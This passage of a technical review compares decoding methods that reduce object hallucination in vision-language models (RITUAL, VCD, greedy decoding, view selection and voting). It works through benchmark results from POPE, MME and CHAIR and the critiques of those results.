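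$$z_\text{VCD} = (1 + \alpha)\, z(V) - \alpha\, z(V').$$

With the same probabilities of "yes" as before, 0.55 on the original and 0.30 on the copy, VCD with its usual $\alpha = 1$ raises the probability to 0.78, whereas RITUAL lowers it to 0.36. VCD raises it because a "yes" that weakens when noise hides the image is a sign that the answer came from the image. RITUAL lowers it because it uses the copy's result as a second estimate of the same answer. As with VASE, which approach makes sense depends on whether the evidence is still visible in the altered image.

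Two studies show both methods on the same question, "How many uncut fruits are in the image?" LLaVA-1.5 answered four. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) calls this a hallucination and reports that the model answered three, two and zero as the noise in the image increased. With VCD it still answered four. In Woo and colleagues' example, RITUAL changed the answer to three. One question proves little, but it shows how subtracting a view can preserve an error that adding a view might correct.

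### RITUAL's results

The main test ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE's yes/no questions about COCO photographs. Each row of the table covers 3,000 questions, half of them about absent objects. The last two columns give the number of times the model said an absent object was there.

| Absent objects | Accuracy, plain sampling | VCD | RITUAL | False "yes", plain sampling | False "yes", RITUAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
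| Random | 84.13% | 85.37% | 88.87% | 267 | 160 |
| Common | 80.87% | 81.10% | 85.83% | 357 | 249 |
| Usual companions of visible objects (adversarial) | 76.23% | 75.60% | 78.80% | 511 | 452 |

RITUAL removed 40 percent of the hallucinations about random objects but only 12 percent of those about objects that often appear with the ones in the photo. Many errors of the second kind come from the scene, which the transformed copy also shows. On adversarial questions, which ask about these commonly paired objects, false "yes" answers rose on two other photo collections, from 847 to 857 on A-OKVQA and from 868 to 890 on GQA. Accuracy still went up by about a point on each because the model missed fewer objects that were really there.

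In captions of up to 64 tokens, the share of sentences with a hallucinated object (measured by CHAIR) fell from 26.2 to 20.6 percent for LLaVA-1.5, from 25.8 to 19.2 percent for mPLUG-Owl2, and from 28.6 to 26.0 percent for InstructBLIP. For a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, POPE accuracy rose by 4.3 points for random objects and 2.0 points for adversarial ones. All these models date from 2023.

Using three copies instead of one barely raised accuracy, from 88.87 to 89.17 percent on the random questions and from 78.80 to 79.07 percent on the adversarial ones.

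### Which transformation helps with which question

Woo and colleagues also ran LLaVA-1.5 with each transformation alone on MME's four hallucination tests. The score on each test is the percentage of questions answered correctly plus the percentage of images with every question answered correctly, so the maximum is 200.

| Second view | Existence | Count | Position | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
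| None | 190 | 140 | 120 | 160 |
| Horizontal flip | 195 | 158 | 112 | 165 |
| Vertical flip | 190 | 140 | 115 | 160 |
| Rotation | 190 | 142 | 117 | 165 |
| Crop | 190 | 123 | 128 | 170 |
| Blur | 195 | 147 | 123 | 170 |
| Colour jitter | 190 | 130 | 127 | 143 |

Crops lower the counting score, flips and rotations lower the position score, and colour jitter lowers the colour score, mostly as one would expect. On left–right questions, the method adds the probability of "left" on the mirrored copy to the probability of "left" on the original, without first swapping "left" and "right" for the mirrored copy.

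However, the scores vary considerably between runs. The counting score without a second view is 140 here, but in the study's repeated runs it averages 121.67 and varies by about 12 points. The fall to 123 after cropping is therefore within the normal variation, as are many of the other differences in the table. On POPE, which has many more questions, the choice of transformation made little difference. The six transformations scored between 88.47 and 89.50 percent on the random questions and between 78.70 and 79.73 percent on the adversarial ones.

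RITUAL+ prompts the model to choose the transformation that would help most, giving it the image, the question and a list of the six transformations with their advantages and drawbacks. In the paper's example, the question is whether there is only one person in the picture. A random crop cut a person out, but with RITUAL+ the model chose a rotation and answered correctly. The table shows the averages over repeated runs on MME.

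| Model | Method | Existence | Count | Position | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Plain sampling | 173.8 | 121.7 | 117.9 | 149.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | RITUAL | 187.5 | 139.6 | 125.0 | 164.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | RITUAL+ | 188.9 | 145.6 | 110.0 | 173.9 |
| InstructBLIP | Plain sampling | 160.4 | 79.2 | 79.6 | 130.4 |
| InstructBLIP | RITUAL | 182.5 | 74.6 | 67.1 | 139.2 |
| InstructBLIP | RITUAL+ | 187.2 | 88.9 | 72.2 | 148.3 |

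With random transformations, InstructBLIP got worse at questions about position and slightly worse at counting. Letting the model choose the transformation, as RITUAL+ does, restored its counting score but recovered only part of the loss on position. With LLaVA-1.5, RITUAL+ scored lower on position than both plain sampling and random transformations, and its score varied by about 22 points between runs. Woo and colleagues introduced RITUAL+ to avoid this kind of harm. Judging by these scores, a model that is poor at spatial questions is also unreliable at recognising which transformations would spoil them.

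### How much of the gain comes from the second view

When Woo and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 only the transformed images, it did worse than with the originals. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, which is puzzling because the transformed images received three quarters of the weight.

If RITUAL really adds probabilities, the addition alone can't explain this. Drawing an answer from a mixture is the same as first drawing a view (the copy three times out of four) and then drawing the answer from that view. For an answer that the first word settles, the expected accuracy is therefore a weighted average of the two separate accuracies:

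$$A_\text{mixed} = \frac{A_\text{original} + 3A_\text{copy}}{4}.$$

When a model does worse on the transformed copies than on the original images, it must also do worse on the mixture than on the originals. Something else must be producing the improvement, and there are two possible explanations.

Step 3, the cut-off for unlikely words, doesn't use the second view, but it makes sampling less random. Yin and colleagues illustrate this with a question about a cell phone, where LLaVA-1.5 gave "no" a probability of 91.2 percent and "yes" 8.8 percent. Plain sampling would produce the wrong answer about one time in eleven. The cut-off removes "yes", because 8.8 is less than a tenth of 91.2, so the model always answers this question correctly. The same thing happens on many easy questions.

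The extreme case is greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. Yin and colleagues tested the cut-off and greedy decoding separately, without a second view, on the same model and photo collection. The table shows how many points of accuracy the cut-off, greedy decoding and RITUAL each gain over plain sampling.

| Absent objects | RITUAL | Cut-off alone | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
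| Random | +4.7 | +1.8 | +3.5 |
| Common | +5.0 | +1.7 | +3.4 |
| Adversarial | +2.6 | +1.6 | +3.4 |

On adversarial questions, greedy decoding on the original image gained more than RITUAL did. On the other two sets, it gained about 70 percent as much. The comparison is rough because the two studies probably used different prompts. With plain sampling, the model answered "yes" 52 percent of the time in one study and 40 percent in the other. Woo and colleagues compared RITUAL with plain sampling but not with greedy decoding, so their tables don't show whether RITUAL is better than greedy decoding. They also tested OPERA, which uses a single view and searches for the most probable answer instead of sampling. It scored 89.37 percent on the random questions and 81.07 percent on the adversarial ones, higher than RITUAL on both.

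The cut-off may also make the second view more useful than the mixture formula suggests. It keeps the copy from changing answers the model is nearly certain about, so the copy affects only doubtful ones. A copy that is worse on average could still be better on those. Nobody has measured this for RITUAL.

**Adding logits instead of probabilities.** The paper is not consistent about what it adds. Its formula adds probabilities, and the project page by Woo and colleagues also describes a linear combination of two probability distributions. An appendix on the weight $\alpha$, however, speaks of the ratio between the output logits. The difference matters a great deal. Adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities:

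$$p(y) \propto p_\text{original}(y) \times p_\text{copy}(y)^{\alpha}.$$

Yamaguchi (2026) deliberately uses the same identity in *Rationale Enhanced Decoding for Multi modal Chain of Thought* to make a model take account of both an image and a written rationale.

With logits, the earlier example of 0.55 and 0.30 gives 0.09 for "yes" instead of 0.36. Adding logits also changes the probability when the second view adds no information. If both views give "yes" a probability of 0.60, adding probabilities leaves it at 0.60, but adding logits with weights 1 and 3 raises it to 0.84, just as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.25 would. So if the software adds logits, RITUAL is partly a way of sampling at a low temperature, and part of its gain would appear even if the two views were identical.

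The tests of different weights fit either explanation. At $\alpha = 0$, which is plain sampling, accuracy on the random questions was 84.13 percent. It rose to 87.73 percent at 0.5, but by only about another point from there to 3.5. A weight of 0.5 therefore gave three quarters of the whole gain, which is odd if the gain comes from the copy's evidence. The default of 3 was also the best of the values tried on these same questions. A run that used the original image as its own second view would separate the effects and take no more compute than the runs in the paper.

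### What critics found about subtracting views

The 2025 and 2026 critiques concern subtractive methods such as VCD, but they matter for RITUAL because it uses the same cut-off and is also compared with plain sampling.

Yin and colleagues first removed the sampling problem by using greedy decoding throughout. VCD then raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the random questions from 87.1 to 88.6 percent but lowered it on the adversarial ones from 83.6 to 81.9. In both cases it made the model answer "yes" more often, because a model given a very noisy picture tends to answer "no", and subtracting that tendency shifts the answer toward "yes". This helps when the model was saying "yes" too rarely and hurts when it wasn't. A crude rule that changed close decisions to "yes" did better than VCD on the random questions, at 89.6 percent, although it has no mechanism for correcting hallucination.

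This objection doesn't apply to RITUAL. On the random questions, it lowered the model's share of "yes" answers from 51.9 to 49.5 percent, and the model gave fewer wrong "yes" answers and fewer wrong "no" answers.

The objection about sampling is harder to answer, and it holds for captions as well as yes/no questions. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had three models describe 500 COCO photographs. The table gives CHAIR's sentence-level scores as percentages, where lower is better. The captions could be much longer than in RITUAL's tests, so these scores are not comparable with RITUAL's.

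| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Cut-off alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

The cut-off did better without VCD's subtraction than with it, and greedy decoding was best for every model. Bendre and colleagues then found that, for LLaVA-1.5, random numbers of a similar size worked better than the actual difference between the two views, improving the score from 57.2 to 51.4 (lower is better).

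They also tested whether VCD pushed harder against LLaVA-1.5's false "yes" answers than its true ones on yes/no questions. The AUC was 0.523, close to guessing, and VCD pushed 96.5 percent of the false answers further towards "yes". A linear detector could read from the model's internal values whether the object was present, well before the model produced its answer. But the noisy run contained nearly as much of this information as the clean run, so most of it cancelled in the subtraction.

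This last result can't be assumed to hold for RITUAL, because addition doesn't cancel what the two views have in common. RITUAL also improved caption scores by a larger proportion (21 percent) than greedy decoding did for LLaVA-1.5 in this study (13 percent). RITUAL may well have a real effect, but the published tests don't show how large it is.

### Choosing the views to trust

A program could combine only the views that look most reliable. Researchers have studied this most in CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by comparing it with text labels. A common method makes 64 random crops and flips of each picture, keeps the views with the most confident predictions, and averages those predictions. A confident prediction is one with low entropy, meaning that nearly all the probability is on one label.

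Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026), in *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, measured how much each step of this method contributes. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs, nearly all of the gain came from choosing the views, which added 18.94 points of accuracy, while averaging added 2.13. A further step that adjusts the model to each picture had no measurable effect.

Choosing better among the views can help only when the averaged answer is wrong and at least one view is right. These cases made up 49 to 73 percent of all errors. On these pictures, confidence ranked the views about as well as chance. The AUC, here the probability that a correct view ranks above a wrong view of the same picture, was 0.503 for one image encoder and 0.501 for another. Over all pictures, it was 0.788 and 0.738.

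The way the pictures were selected could have biased this comparison. Confident views tend to agree with one another, so selecting pictures on which the average is wrong might select those on which the confident views are wrong together. The result barely changed when Sukumar and Thayasiyam split the 64 views at random, using one half to decide whether a picture belonged in the test and the other half to compute the AUC.

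Keeping the confident views gave 20.15 percent accuracy on those pictures, and keeping random ones gave 17.17 percent. An oracle that knew the correct label and picked from the same views reached 84.03 percent, so selecting by confidence achieved about a twentieth of the oracle's improvement over random selection.

Entropy measures how concentrated a prediction is, regardless of which label has the highest probability. A prediction of 90 percent "dog" and 10 percent "cat" has the same entropy as one of 10 percent "dog" and 90 percent "cat". A crop that shows 8 percent of the picture, all of it background, can still produce a confident label, so selecting views by low entropy may rank that crop above a view that contains the whole animal.

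The proposed remedy uses something the program knows without asking the model, namely how much of the picture each crop contains. It ranks the views of a picture by confidence and by area, and combines the ranks:

$$\text{score} = (1-\omega)\, r_\text{confidence} + \omega\, r_\text{area}.$$

This was more accurate than confidence alone on 14 of 15 datasets, but the advance is modest. On the pictures where a better choice could help, area alone had an AUC of only 0.510. The new rule also has two settings fitted to data (on pictures other than those being scored), while the old rule kept its published settings.

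### From classifiers to models that write

The figure of 49 to 73 percent doesn't transfer directly, since it depends on having 64 attempts and many labels. On a yes/no question, any disagreement means that at least one view gives the right answer. The warning about confidence probably does transfer. A vision-language model can also give a confident answer from an uninformative crop, and its language prior is a further source of confidence unrelated to the picture.

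This is consistent with the earlier finding that a model's confidence predicts which answers are stable. That finding compares different questions, while the audit compares views of one picture after the average is already wrong. At that point, confidence may provide no further information.

RITUAL doesn't rank its views, but adding probabilities gives confident views more influence. Suppose three equally weighted views give "yes" probabilities of 0.95, 0.40 and 0.40. The average is 0.58, so the answer is "yes", although "no" is more probable in two of the three views. If the confident view is a small crop, it shouldn't decide the answer.

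Crop area could also be used to weight the answers. Woo and colleagues specify only the output size of their crops, and the default settings of the software library they used allow a crop to keep as little as 8 percent of the picture. RITUAL would give such a crop three times the weight of the full photograph. Reducing the weight of small crops would be easy, but it is untested, and it would not help in choosing between the original and its mirror image, which have the same area.

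### Voting over generated views

Another way to correct an answer is to ask about each view separately and take a vote. This needs only the answers, so it also works with a commercial model that doesn't release its word probabilities.

Two views are not enough. If the original is wrong with probability $e_0$ and the copy with probability $e_1$, and a coin settles every tie, the combined error is

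$$\frac{e_0 + e_1}{2},$$

which is never better than the better view alone. Bai, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Can One-Shot Test-Time Data Augmentation Help with Generalization?*, derive a benefit from disagreement even with two views, but their formula counts a tie as a quarter of an error. A program that has to answer yes or no will get half of its coin tosses wrong. With three or more views, a vote can do better than any one of them, provided that the views are accurate enough and don't all fail together.

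The altered views come from an image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5. The program first rotates, stretches and slightly shifts the picture. It then adds some noise, which the generator removes, guided by the original. This is meant to give more variety than a flip without changing what the picture shows.

For the test, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 3,000 adversarial POPE questions with one word each, and every view had one vote.

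| Method | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 78.83% | 77.41% |
| Original and two generated views | 79.57% | 77.49% |
| Original and four generated views | 81.13% | 79.08% |
| VCD | 80.88% | 81.33% |

Four extra views corrected 69 more answers than they spoiled, and two extra views only 22. VCD was about as accurate as the larger vote with two runs of the model instead of five. (F1 is calculated here for the "yes" answers.)

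This study has the same sampling problem, because it follows VCD's decoding procedure, which draws words at random, and has no control that asks five times about the unchanged picture. A vote over those five answers would also improve accuracy, because the model leans towards the right answer on most of these questions. If it gives the right answer with a probability of 0.8 each time, the majority of five independent tries is right with a probability of 0.94. Where the model leans towards a wrong answer, the vote would make that answer more likely. In the tests by Yin and colleagues, a single greedy run on the original pictures reached 83.6 percent on the adversarial COCO questions, more than the study's vote of five.

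In a separate test on image classification, Bai and colleagues compared generated views with ordinary rotations, distortions and colour changes. The classifier had to assign pictures to one of five classes after seeing one example of each, and was right 63.31 percent of the time without extra views. Accuracy rose to 67.08 percent with one generated view per picture, but fell to 57.89 percent with the ordinary changes. It rose to 77.99 percent with one additional real photograph of the same kind of object, which contains new evidence that altered copies lack.

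A generator can supply detail that the original image lacks, but that detail is a guess. The generator may even add an object that usually appears in such scenes. For the POPE test, the researchers used a low noise level, which keeps the changes small and presumably limits this risk.

### What correction costs

RITUAL runs the model twice for every token. On LLaVA-1.5, this raised the time per token from 22 to 43 milliseconds, the same as for VCD. RITUAL+ took 69 milliseconds because it needs an additional run to choose a transformation, and OPERA took 308 milliseconds. Voting with four generated views needs five runs of the model and four of the image generator. With a fast method, generating one view took 0.23 seconds at a fairly high noise level.

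Greedy decoding needs one run and no second view of the image. For anyone who now samples answers to yes/no questions, it is the method to try first and the baseline for measuring any correction method.

Correction can also make right answers wrong, and average accuracy doesn't show how many. Yin and colleagues recommend that studies report this number separately. The published totals for RITUAL give only the net effect. On the random questions, false "yes" answers fell by 107, but the method may have corrected 107 answers and spoiled none, or corrected 150 and spoiled 43. A user who sees only a combined "no" at 0.64 also can't tell whether the two views agreed. Showing each view's probability would reveal this without running the model again.
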